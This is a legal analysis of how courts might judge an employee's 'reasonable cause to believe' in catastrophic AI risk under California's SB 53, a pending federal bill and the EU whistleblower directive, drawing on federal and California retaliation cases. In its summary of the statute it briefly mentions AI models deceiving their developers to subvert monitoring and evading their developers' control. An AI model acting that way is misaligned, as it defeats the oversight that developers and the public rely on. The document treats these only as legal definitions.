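# What evidence should count as a reasonable belief of catastrophic AI risk

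## What does AI law mean by a reasonable belief in catastrophic risk?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Since January 2026, California has had such a law for the companies that train the largest AI models. Suppose a safety researcher at one of these companies tests a new model before its release and finds that it can coach people with no laboratory training most of the way through growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has fallen ill, the researcher's manager thinks the test exaggerates the problem, and the release is going ahead. The researcher writes to the state's Attorney General and loses their job a month later. Their legal protection depends on whether they had good enough reason to believe in the danger on the day they wrote the letter, not on whether the model would have led to an epidemic, which nobody may ever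 find out.

A reasonable belief, in this sense, is a sincere belief that an informed, disinterested person could also reach on the facts available to the believer. The idea is old and easy to apply when a bookkeeper has seen a forged invoice, but it is harder to apply when the evidence is a test score or a disagreement between experts and the harm is in the future, if it happens at all.

That problem rarely arose under older laws, because most of them protect only reports of violations. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the letter as an example of how AI companies keep their insiders quiet. California's SB 53 and the main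 federal bill protect reports of danger as well as violations.

The researcher's test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers usually set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They describe their tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 after *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), builds on all of these. Under it, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers its thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which it may do in the system card. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services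 summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. So an employee's evidence will often be the developer's own raw results, which the developer has already summarised publicly.

### What SB 53 covers

The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code. They bind frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developers' publication duties, in section 22757.11 and following of the Business and Professions Code, concern "frontier" models above that threshold, but the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation" model, a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A researcher at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from one of its small models.

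This protection applies only to a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes the researcher in the example, but probably not a salesperson who sees the same result on a colleague's screen. The definition does not mention contractors. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, which protects reports of violations of law, including violations of SB 53. They are therefore unprotected if they report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI, a legal research organisation, made the same point about the general statute when it welcomed a federal bill that would protect reports of danger even where no law is broken.

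The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives developers' incident reports under the same Act.

Two kinds of report qualify. One is that the developer has violated the Act, for example by publishing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The other is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than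 $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

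This definition can exclude very large harms. If a model helped thieves take $10 million from each of 200 firms over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold unless a court treated them all as one incident. The definition may also exclude an attack on a power grid in which a human hacker directs the model step by step, however large the damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful supervision, although the weapons category includes human misuse. The Act also excludes risks from information already public in substantially similar form, lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in share prices.

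Legislators changed these thresholds while the bill was pending. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A later analysis by the committee lists several amendments that had narrowed the bill, including one that folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. After that change, a finding that the model has a dangerous capability does not by itself meet the test. The researcher also needs some reason to connect the capability to an event large enough to meet the statutory threshold.

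SB 53 treats test results differently when it defines what a developer must report. A developer has to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but this doesn't include deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The employee's protection has no such exclusion, so an alarming evaluation may give a researcher something to report even when the company has no reportable incident.

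### A belief about a danger from a risk

The danger test stacks three uncertain things on top of each other.

The standard has three layers of uncertainty, each inside the one before: the belief, the danger and the catastrophic risk. First, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe", California's wording for a reasonable belief, and may be wrong about the facts. Perhaps the test had a scoring error, or the volunteers who did well had more training than they admitted. Second, even if the test is right, the company's activities may not put anyone in danger, because the company might keep the model on a locked server or add filters that work. Third, the catastrophic risk is a matter of probability even for someone who knows everything about the model and its safeguards.

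Suppose the researcher is 60% confident that the test result is sound. The researcher thinks that if it is sound, there is a 2% chance that someone will use the model to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one attack, and that if it is unsound, the chance is close to zero. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then about 1.2%. SB 53 requires a belief that a danger from a *risk* exists, and someone can be quite sure of a small risk. An employer's lawyer might object that nobody can reasonably believe in an event that is almost 99% likely not to happen, but the law doesn't require a belief that the catastrophe will occur.

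The Act gives no number for how large the risk must be, and it doesn't define "material", "substantial" or "reasonable cause to believe". It is also unclear what "danger" adds, since danger and risk mean much the same thing in ordinary English, and a danger "resulting from" a risk is an odd construction. Courts generally try to give each word in a statute some effect. The word most likely to have one here is "specific", which would distinguish a report about a particular model, test and release from a general fear of advanced AI.

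California does define a reasonable belief in danger elsewhere in its Labor Code. Section 1139, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers employees who think their workplace is unsafe in an emergency. Their belief is reasonable if a reasonable person, under the circumstances the employee knew of at the time, would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury. The definition applies only to its own chapter, so no court has to apply it to AI, but it shows that the state's lawmakers have chosen to judge such a belief by what the employee knew when deciding. The test is a little stricter than the general idea of a reasonable belief, because it requires that a reasonable person *would* reach the conclusion. Where informed people disagree, many of them *could* reach a conclusion that a typical one would not.

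SB 53 sets a lower standard for anonymous internal reports. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. A covered employee may use it if he or she "believes in good faith that the information indicates" a danger of the same kind. Good faith requires only sincerity, so an employee who honestly misreads a graph meets the standard even if any competent colleague would have spotted the error. "Indicates" is also weaker than "discloses", the verb in the main rule. The California Legislature plainly regarded good faith and reasonableness as different things, because another part of the Act excuses a developer's false statement about risk only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

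Anyone who uses the anonymous process is entitled to monthly updates on the company's investigation. The company must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee with a sincere but unreasonable belief may use the process, but the ban on retaliation is in a different subdivision, which requires reasonable cause. If the company works out who wrote the report, the text gives that employee no clear protection against retaliation.

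### What the employee has to prove

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a claim as established. American law has several, which can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest. A bare suspicion is the weakest and justifies very little action. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts, and police officers need it to stop someone briefly in the street. Probable cause, the standard for an arrest, requires a fair probability, which need not reach one half. A preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not, and is the standard in most civil lawsuits. Clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is required for criminal convictions and does not apply to an SB 53 claim.

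"Reasonable cause to believe" has no official place in the ranking of standards of proof, but SB 53's rules on temporary court orders give some indication of how demanding it is. Under those rules, a judge should grant an employee interim relief on a showing that "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred." Interim relief comes before a full trial, when neither side has proved its case. Requiring as strong a showing then as at trial would make little sense, which suggests that reasonable cause is a lower standard than "more likely than not."

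The burden of proof at trial is separate from what the employee must have believed. The side with the burden must supply the evidence, and loses if it does not. A researcher who sues must first show that the letter was a protected disclosure. In an ordinary civil case, a preponderance of the evidence is enough, so the researcher must show that they more likely than not had reasonable cause to believe in the danger. The danger itself can be improbable, and the court does not have to decide whether it was real.

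The researcher must next show, again by a preponderance of the evidence, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not be the main reason. (The drafters wrote "proscribed" activity in this subdivision, but evidently meant "protected".) The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. A layoff list that included the researcher's name and was drawn up before the letter might be enough.

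The company's heavy burden concerns motive: it must show that it would have dismissed the researcher even without the letter. Proving beyond any doubt that its model was harmless does not by itself show this. The quality of the evidence about AI risk matters at the first step, where the researcher's belief is in question, so a company that wants to dispute the evaluations must do it there.

### The federal bills and the European directive

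Congress has had a bill since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). The EU's general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The three texts differ in ways that would matter to the researcher.

| | SB 53 | S. 1792 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
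| Belief | "reasonable cause to believe" | "reasonably believes" | "reasonable grounds to believe" |
| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | A breach of EU law in the fields the directive covers |
| Minimum size of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion for danger reports; none for violations | None | None |
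| People covered | Employees with safety duties at frontier developers | Current and former employees and contractors | A wide range of workers, including contractors and former staff |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Pending | In force |

The federal bill sets no minimum number of casualties, and it includes dangers to national security, which SB 53 does not list. It covers dangers that AI "may pose", a weaker phrase than SB 53's "pose". It describes the danger as "substantial and specific", a phrase from the law that protects federal government employees. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have never read this phrase as requiring a catastrophe, and they consider the federal approach considerably broader than California's. SB 53 says "specific and substantial" instead. The change in order does not seem to affect the meaning, though a California court could decide that it does.

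Unlike SB 53, the federal bill requires the employee to reasonably believe that there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, not just that the danger exists. If the researcher finds the result on Monday and writes to a regulator on Tuesday, before the company has decided anything, it is not obvious that any failure has occurred yet. This difficulty does not arise for security lapses, because the bill separately protects reports of any lapse that "could potentially" let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, with no need to show that anyone has tried.

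S. 1792 takes its burdens of proof from the aviation whistleblower statute, so a trial would proceed much as in California. The employee would first have to show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The bill would not protect disclosures to the press. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes protecting such disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

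In July 2026 PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page, an online bill tracker, still listed the bill with the Senate's health and labor committee. Its supporters have also tried to add its provisions to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On June 24, 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed amendment 6115 to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792. They say it extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already did so. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means it is available for a vote but nobody has yet called it up.

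Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill on July 14 over objections to the war in Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary still cited the measure by its Senate bill number. There is no sign that the Senate has voted on amendment 6115. A separate June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has its own section against retaliation.

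The European directive instead protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. Reporters who make an honest mistake keep their protection, and their motives are irrelevant. But the information has to concern a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as unlawful conduct. People can report reasonable suspicions, and breaches that have not happened yet if they are "very likely to occur". That demanding standard applies to the breach, not to the harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a European counterpart of the researcher would argue that the company is neglecting that duty, and would not have to show that an epidemic is likely. The directive also protects some public disclosures,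 including those where the reporter has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

Of the three texts, only SB 53 is both in force and written for catastrophic AI risk. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists the law's definitions as current from January 1, 2026. No court appears to have applied its test by early December 2026, but retaliation suits seldom reach judgment within eleven months. The number of reports is also unknown, because the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. For now, the test's meaning has to come from court rulings on employees' fears of other dangers.

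## When have courts found a belief in a future danger reasonable?

Most of the useful rulings come from disputes between the United States government and its employees. In 1978, Congress first protected federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 keeps the phrase. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, and then appeal to the Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. Judges examine the employee's belief and the danger separately, and a report can fail on either. An employee may have excellent evidence of something too remote to count as a danger, or may describe a grave danger based only on rumor.

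### The disinterested observer

The usual test for whether a belief is reasonable comes from the case of John White. He ran the off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where outside colleges did the teaching. In 1992 the Air Force introduced quality standards for these colleges. At a meeting that May, White said that the standards were too burdensome and would leave people on the base with fewer courses, and that the colleges had had too little notice. Within a month, a supervisor who had lost confidence in White's ability to support the new system moved him to a lower-graded job for 120 days at the same pay. White claimed that this was retaliation for reporting gross mismanagement, and the Act also protects such reports.

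The Board agreed with White. According to the Department of Justice's *White v. Lachance* brief to the Supreme Court, the Board considered a belief reasonable if the employee was familiar with the conduct and sincerely thought it was gross mismanagement, and if colleagues in a similar position thought so too. White met this test because he had supporters, but the Board never examined the standards themselves for flaws.

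The Federal Circuit reversed. In *Lachance v. White*, Chief Judge Mayer (1999) replaced the Board's rule with a new test. It asks whether a disinterested observer, given the main facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably see gross mismanagement in what the government did. Courts now apply the same test to every kind of report that the Act protects, including reports of danger.

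The observer is disinterested, so a conclusion that only someone with a stake in the matter would draw does not count. Mayer expected the Board to consider personal bias by White and his supporters. The observer relies on the facts available to the employee, not on those that emerged later at trial, and only has to be *able* to reach the conclusion reasonably. In *Herman v. Department of Justice*, also from 1999, the Federal Circuit instead used a stricter wording, asking what a reasonable person "would conclude". Congress settled the wording in 2012, when it added the disinterested-observer test to the Act with the word "could".

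The agreement of White's colleagues was not enough because more people holding an opinion does not give it a basis, and people who do the same job often share the same grievances. The Department of Justice compared the Board's rule to a search warrant. A judge cannot find probable cause just because several police officers think a house is suspicious; somebody has to tell the judge what the officers saw. Mayer allowed that colleagues' views "may be of some relevance". For example, if five engineers who have read the same data independently draw the same conclusion, that is some evidence that the data support it, but the court still has to look at the data.

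Mayer was also plainly worried about employees who lose an internal argument and then call it whistleblowing. The Act, he wrote, is not "a weapon in arguments over policy or a shield for insubordinate conduct". He added that any review of the Air Force's standards would start by presuming that officials do their jobs properly, and that only "irrefragable" (undeniable) proof could overcome this presumption. White's lawyers told the Supreme Court that this made whistleblower claims nearly impossible to win. The Department of Justice replied that the presumption concerned whether mismanagement had occurred, and that employees did not have to rebut it with undeniable proof to show a reasonable belief. The 2012 amendments also let substantial evidence rebut the presumption. The presumption applies to public officials, so a private AI developer could not rely on it.

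After examining the standards, the Board ultimately found that White had no reasonable belief in gross mismanagement. The Federal Circuit affirmed in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), an opinion by Judge Dyk issued more than twelve years after the meeting. The court held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if no reasonable person could dispute that it is a mistake. That rule later caused trouble for a police chief who had reported a danger.

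### Rumour and the duty to check

The Act protects an employee's reasonable belief even if later facts show it was false. But the employee needs facts to support the belief, and a court applied this requirement strictly in a case involving a group of police officers in Washington, D.C.

In 2004 the officers wanted paid off-duty work as security guards at Gallery Place, a new shopping mall, and needed the police department's permission. Some applications stalled because the department was investigating whether one officer, Martin Freeman, had been illegally arranging such work for others. Meanwhile the mall agreed to pay the department for on-duty officers instead. A lawyer for the officers' union sent the mayor a letter accusing the department of delaying the applications to force the mall to hire on-duty officers. The department later disciplined several of the officers, who sued under the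 District's whistleblower statute. A jury awarded one of them, Sean McLaughlin, $12,665.

The District's highest court took away the award. In *Freeman v. District of Columbia*, Judge Glickman (2012) reviewed McLaughlin's testimony and found almost no basis for the accusation. McLaughlin had believed a shocking story that the department was pressuring the mall, but he could not remember who had told him, and he had not asked his supervisors or the officer in charge of such contracts.

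Under the federal test, which the District's courts also use, the observer knows facts that are "readily ascertainable" by the employee. The trial judge had let the verdict stand on the reasoning that McLaughlin might therefore benefit from supporting facts that he never looked up but easily could have. Glickman rejected this because it would create "a lottery scheme" in which people make accusations blindly and win protection if evidence happens to turn up. He read the phrase as stopping employees from ignoring facts that count against their suspicion. McLaughlin knew that the investigation was the official reason for the delay. The department had also approved the applications of officers who were not under investigation, which made little sense if it wanted to leave the mall without off-duty guards.

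Glickman's opinion also distinguishes an employee's reason to believe the underlying facts from the reason to think those facts amount to wrongdoing. An employee needs both. Most cases are about the second, because nobody doubts the facts. McLaughlin had trouble with both. When his lawyer asked what was illegal, he answered that in fifteen years he had never known the police to solicit this kind of business, but local law allows it. A researcher who ran an AI evaluation has much better reason to believe its result than a colleague who only heard about the score.

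The duty to check has limits. Glickman wrote of "willful or inexcusable blindness" and of facts that McLaughlin should have known, and the federal test refers only to readily ascertainable facts. Neither standard requires an employee to run a private investigation or obtain files that the employer keeps locked.

### How California courts read "reasonable cause"

SB 53's phrase "reasonable cause to believe" also appears in section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, and courts have interpreted it there several times since 2020. Those rulings concern reports of violations, so they help show when a belief is reasonable but not how large a danger has to be.

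California's Supreme Court has held that the phrase requires objective reasonableness, as the federal test does. The case, *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023), involved a nightclub bartender whose employer fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities after she complained about unpaid wages. The main dispute was over the word "disclose". A lower court had thought that she could not disclose the missing wages to the man who had failed to pay them, because he already knew. Justice Liu disagreed, holding that a report can be a disclosure even if the recipient already has the information. This matters under SB 53, which uses the same verb, because a researcher who takes an alarming result to a manager will often be describing something the company already has on its servers.

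In California, a jury normally decides whether a belief was objectively reasonable, which makes the test less forbidding in practice than it sounds. A judge may decide the question alone only if reasonable people could not disagree about the answer. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this rule in *Killgore v. SpecPro*. Killgore was working on an environmental review of a proposed landing zone for assault helicopters. He objected that his team had to leave out earlier helicopter operations, although the old and new flights together might have a significant effect. The trial judge ruled that he had no reasonable cause to believe this was unlawful. The Ninth Circuit reversed and left the matter to a jury, partly because other members of the team may have shared his belief.

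In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided in *Veto v. The Boeing Company* that no reasonable jury could find an employee's belief reasonable. Veto had complained of smelling marijuana at work eight times in writing and about half a dozen times in conversation. Boeing investigated every complaint, and the investigators smelled no marijuana, found no drug equipment and saw nobody who seemed impaired. Fourteen people who worked close to the colleague he suspected gave no sign of suspecting anything, and Veto admitted that he had never seen anyone use or possess the drug. A security supervisor said that other staff had made similar complaints, but the statement was too vague to help Veto. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

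Both decisions treat colleagues' reactions much as Mayer did. Colleagues' agreement helped Killgore and their silence hurt Veto, but neither was conclusive. *Veto* also suggests that a belief can become less reasonable as investigations fail to support it. One complaint about a smell may be reasonable, but a fourteenth needs new evidence if thirteen investigations have found nothing. How much an investigation should count must depend on who did it and how well. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to discuss that, since Veto seems to have had only his own sense of smell to set against Boeing's findings.

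In 2025, a California appeal court protected a worker who had misread the law. Manuel Contreras found out that his employer, Green Thumb Produce, was paying colleagues more for similar work. He complained that this broke the Equal Pay Act, and the company fired him. The Act forbids only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras did not think his was based on any of those, so the trial judge threw out the jury's whistleblower verdict in his favour. The Court of Appeal restored it, according to a summary of the case in Plaintiff Magazine's *2026 February* (2026). A deputy labor commissioner had told Contreras that the company might have violated the law, and he had read an official list of questions and answers that a person without legal training could easily misunderstand. The appeal judges said that they would not have made his mistake themselves, but that a lay person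 reasonably could.

McLaughlin and Contreras both thought that something lawful was illegal. Contreras had checked with the agency that enforces the rules and came away with a wrong answer, while McLaughlin "knew" and asked nobody. The different results make sense if reasonableness depends more on how someone reached a belief than on whether it is true. However, an employee cannot rely on a law that does not exist, according to *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, a note on the case by the law firm Manatt.

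If courts forgive mistakes because a lay person made them, experts should expect less forgiveness within their own field. Mayer cited an earlier case in which a Treasury employee's claim was untenable because someone with his experience as an examiner should have known better. But expertise also gives a belief more weight when the evidence is thin, as the police chief's case showed. AI safety researchers will usually be experts, which should help them when they interpret a test but count against them if they overlook an obvious flaw in it.

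An employee with a reasonable belief can still lose if the employer proves that it would have taken the same action for other reasons. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a county employee argued before the California Court of Appeal that she had reasonably believed it was unlawful to give her work below her grade. She lost because the county proved that it would have ended her probationary appointment anyway.

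### The police chief's warning

Teresa Chambers became chief of the United States Park Police in February 2002. Her officers patrolled Washington's monuments and parks and some of the roads around the city. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the Park Police. Chambers thought the force already had too few officers to keep the public safe, and she said so to a *Washington Post* reporter on November 20. On December 2, the day the article appeared, she made the same case to a congressional staff member.

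That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, restricted her contact with the press. Three days later the Interior Department put her on leave, and on December 17 Murphy proposed to dismiss her on six charges of misconduct. She was dismissed in July 2004. An administrative judge upheld four of the charges. Two were based on the interview, in which Chambers had talked publicly about security in the parks and on the roads and had revealed a budget request. The other two were for failing to carry out instructions and going outside the chain of command.

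The Board refused to treat her warnings as protected disclosures. It called them a "policy disagreement over which reasonable minds might differ" and applied the rule from White's case, which protects an employee's criticism of a policy only if the policy is indefensible. That rule would leave most reports of danger in public services unprotected, because most of those dangers come from decisions that somebody can defend, such as funding one patrol instead of another.

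The Federal Circuit sent the case back. Judge Prost (2008), in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, held that the Board had applied the gross mismanagement test to a report of danger, although Congress had listed the two separately. She accepted that dividing up a police budget is "a quintessential management decision" and that any such decision could be said to create some risk. But an employee may report the danger that results from a policy even if reasonable people support it. Mayer, who had written *Lachance*, dissented because he thought Chambers should lose anyway, but he agreed that employees may disclose a substantial and specific danger without fear of reprisal even when a legitimate policy creates it.

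So to defeat a claim under this reading, an AI company would have to argue that the danger was too small or too vague, or that nobody with the employee's information could reasonably have believed in it. Showing that its managers had weighed the risks and made a defensible decision to release the model would not be enough.

When the case returned to the Board, its two members agreed that Chambers should lose, but for different reasons. She appealed again, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, Judge Dyk (2010) found that one statement in the newspaper article clearly deserved protection. Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four.

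Dyk reasoned that more traffic accidents are a serious danger to the public, that the harm was certain because it had already begun, and that Chambers had identified a precise cause, down to the number of missing officers. He also considered her belief in that cause reasonable, because Murphy himself had acknowledged that changes in highway staffing could affect traffic safety, and Chambers was an expert on public safety who knew the roads in question.

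The evidence of causation was modest. Accidents can also rise because of bad weather or heavier traffic, and Dyk did not ask for a study that ruled these out. An expert's judgment and a concession from the other side were enough for a reasonable belief, though they would have been weak evidence that the staffing cuts *did* cause the accidents.

Chambers had also told the reporter that she had a $12 million shortfall to cover that year and had asked for $8 million more for the next. Her lawyers argued that the request was part of a single warning that too little money meant too few officers, and therefore danger. Dyk refused to protect it because a budget figure does not describe a danger, as Chambers had admitted. Courts may therefore assess each statement in a report separately. Veto had a similar problem with a separate claim under California's workplace-safety law, which requires only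 good faith. His complaints were mainly about moving his desk or working from home, and the Ninth Circuit found that he had never expressed a concern about safety.

Chambers had also said that there were no longer enough officers to protect Washington's green spaces. This is the part of her warning most like a warning about AI misuse, and Dyk did not decide whether it was protected. One of the Board's members would have protected it. Mayer, in his 2008 dissent, had dismissed her fears about "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors" as far too unspecific. Dyk did not have to choose between these views, because the department had based the whole charge about security remarks on one set of statements, and protection for the traffic statement was enough to defeat it. The court told the Board to reconsider the dismissal on the remaining charges, and in January 2011 the Board ordered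 the government to give Chambers her job back.

### Likelihood, timing and consequences

Prost's 2008 opinion is the main source for what makes a danger "substantial and specific". She named three factors, and Dyk repeated them two years later:

- the likelihood that the danger will result in harm;
- when the harm may occur;
- the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences.

Prost wrote that a disclosure "should not enjoy protection" if the harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions". She also said that a harm likely in the immediate or near future counts for much more than one likely only in the distant future. Dyk reviewed earlier cases and found that employees had succeeded where the harm had already happened or was likely in the reasonably foreseeable future. Neither judge gave a percentage for likelihood or a number of months for timing.

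Prost used likelihood and timing to judge whether a danger is "specific", and consequences to judge whether it is "substantial". This is a strange use of "specific", because in ordinary English a detailed description of an unlikely accident is still specific. The statute requires a danger to be both. On a strict reading, if an employee warns of a danger that is too improbable, it does not count as specific, however large the possible disaster.

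An insurer would multiply the probability of a harm by its size. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected toll as a certainty of 10 deaths, and many people would be more anxious to hear about the 1% chance. Under Prost's factors, the 10 certain deaths are an easy case, while the 1% chance may be "improbable". Perhaps she didn't mean to go that far, since she described the factors as guides, Dyk introduced them with "among these", and judges usually weigh factors together instead of treating each as a requirement. But the sentence about improbable conditions has no exception for very large harms. None was needed in *Chambers*, which was about car accidents and crime in parks.

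The reasonable-belief test softens this somewhat. An employee doesn't have to prove that harm was likely, only that a disinterested observer could reasonably think so. When informed people give very different estimates of a probability, an employee who takes one of the higher estimates seriously may still pass the test.

### Reports made before anyone was hurt

*Herman* is the harshest of the precedents. As Prost summarised it, the Federal Circuit held that disclosing "a danger only potentially arising in the future" is not protected. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a danger is by definition something that may hurt people later. It also wouldn't fit the rest of the statute, since the Federal Circuit had held by 2008 that an employee reporting lawbreaking need only reasonably believe that a violation is imminent. After quoting *Herman*, Prost treated timing as a matter of degree,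 which would be pointless if every future danger were excluded.

The Senate committee behind the 1978 law evidently wanted to protect some reports of future harm. In its report, the committee would have protected a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency did too little for the environment. The Board later concluded from this that reporting a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" isn't protected if the peril involves no particular person, place or thing.

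The rule against "improbable conditions" makes more sense if it excludes dangers whose existence rests on a string of guesses, rather than all unlikely disasters. The committee gave the engineer's report as an example of a disclosure that plainly deserves protection, though the chance of disaster in any given month may be tiny. A reactor with a poor cooling system will probably run for years without killing anyone, because a disaster requires something else to go wrong first, such as a broken pipe or a power failure, and then the backup has to fail as well. But the engineer can point to a defect that exists today in a particular machine and explain how it would lead to a disaster.

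Dyk collected four earlier cases in which employees who had reported dangers succeeded at some stage. In two of the four, the employee showed only that the Board had jurisdiction. The Board needs jurisdiction before it can hear evidence, and sufficiently detailed allegations are enough to establish it. To win on the merits, an employee has to prove that the disclosure qualifies for protection. The table adds the traffic statement to these four cases.

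| Case | What the employee reported | Harm by the time of the report | What the ruling decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Braga* (1992) | Body armour too weak for the mines that soldiers would really face | None mentioned | Merits: protected |
| *Wojcicki* (1996) | Sandblasting that endangered workers' health | The employee had coughed up blood | Merits: protected |
| *Woodworth* (2007) | Toxic residue from missile blasts | Skin, eye and nose irritation; sinus infections | Jurisdiction only |
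| *Johnston* (2008) | A plan to give safety management of nuclear transport to underqualified staff | None mentioned | Jurisdiction only |
| *Chambers* (2010) | Too few officers on a parkway | More traffic accidents | Merits: protected |

*Braga v. Department of the Army* is the best precedent for someone who wants to report a danger before it hurts anybody. A designer of body armour for soldiers found that real anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the ones the Army had told him to design for. Soldiers who relied on the armour would be in grave danger of being killed or maimed. The Board held that his complaint was protected, without pointing to any casualties. The harm was easy to foresee, though, because the mines existed, the gap between them and the specification could be measured, and soldiers were going to wear the armour. Mayer distinguished Chambers's fears about crime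 on this ground, since *Braga* concerned a "real-world" danger.

*Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* is weaker authority, although it looks even more helpful. Johnston worked for an agency responsible for moving nuclear weapons and materials safely, and she objected to a proposed policy that would have handed safety management to people without the right education or experience. The change had not happened and nothing had gone wrong yet. An accident would have required the agency to adopt the plan and the new managers to then make a serious mistake. The Federal Circuit held that her allegations were detailed enough to give the Board jurisdiction, but it did not hold that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. An employee could therefore cite *Johnston* to argue that such a claim should be heard, but would be overstating it by citing it as a victory on the merits.

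*Braga* is therefore the only one of these rulings on the merits that involves no injury. The case concerned a defect that an engineer could measure in a product on its way to users.

### Would a California court follow the federal factors?

No federal ruling binds a California court on the meaning of a California statute. But SB 53's "specific and substantial danger" is so close to the federal phrase that a developer's lawyers would certainly cite *Chambers*. They would argue that the California Legislature borrowed words whose settled meaning excludes improbable and distant harm. They could add that Liu called parallel federal protections "instructive" when he interpreted the word "disclose".

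Other parts of Liu's opinion are more helpful to employees. He wrote that Congress's views on similar statutes do not control the meaning of California's. He also noted that courts construe the Labor Code liberally in favour of employees, and that code contains SB 53's whistleblower rules. He was aware, too, that Congress had overruled several Federal Circuit decisions in 2012 because they protected too little. Those decisions were about what counts as a disclosure, not how likely a danger must be, but their overruling might make a California judge less inclined to defer to the Federal Circuit's narrower readings.

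The best argument against copying the factors is that SB 53 requires a belief about a *risk*, and the catastrophe itself may be neither probable nor near. If a rule excluding improbable harm were strictly applied, the danger provision would protect almost no one except an employee who thinks a model will probably help to kill more than 50 people soon. If lawmakers had wanted protection that narrow, they would have had little reason to refer to risk.

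Federal judges would have less room to depart from *Chambers* if Congress passed S. 1792, because the bill uses the federal phrase. Employees could still cite the bill's words "may pose" to argue for departing from it.

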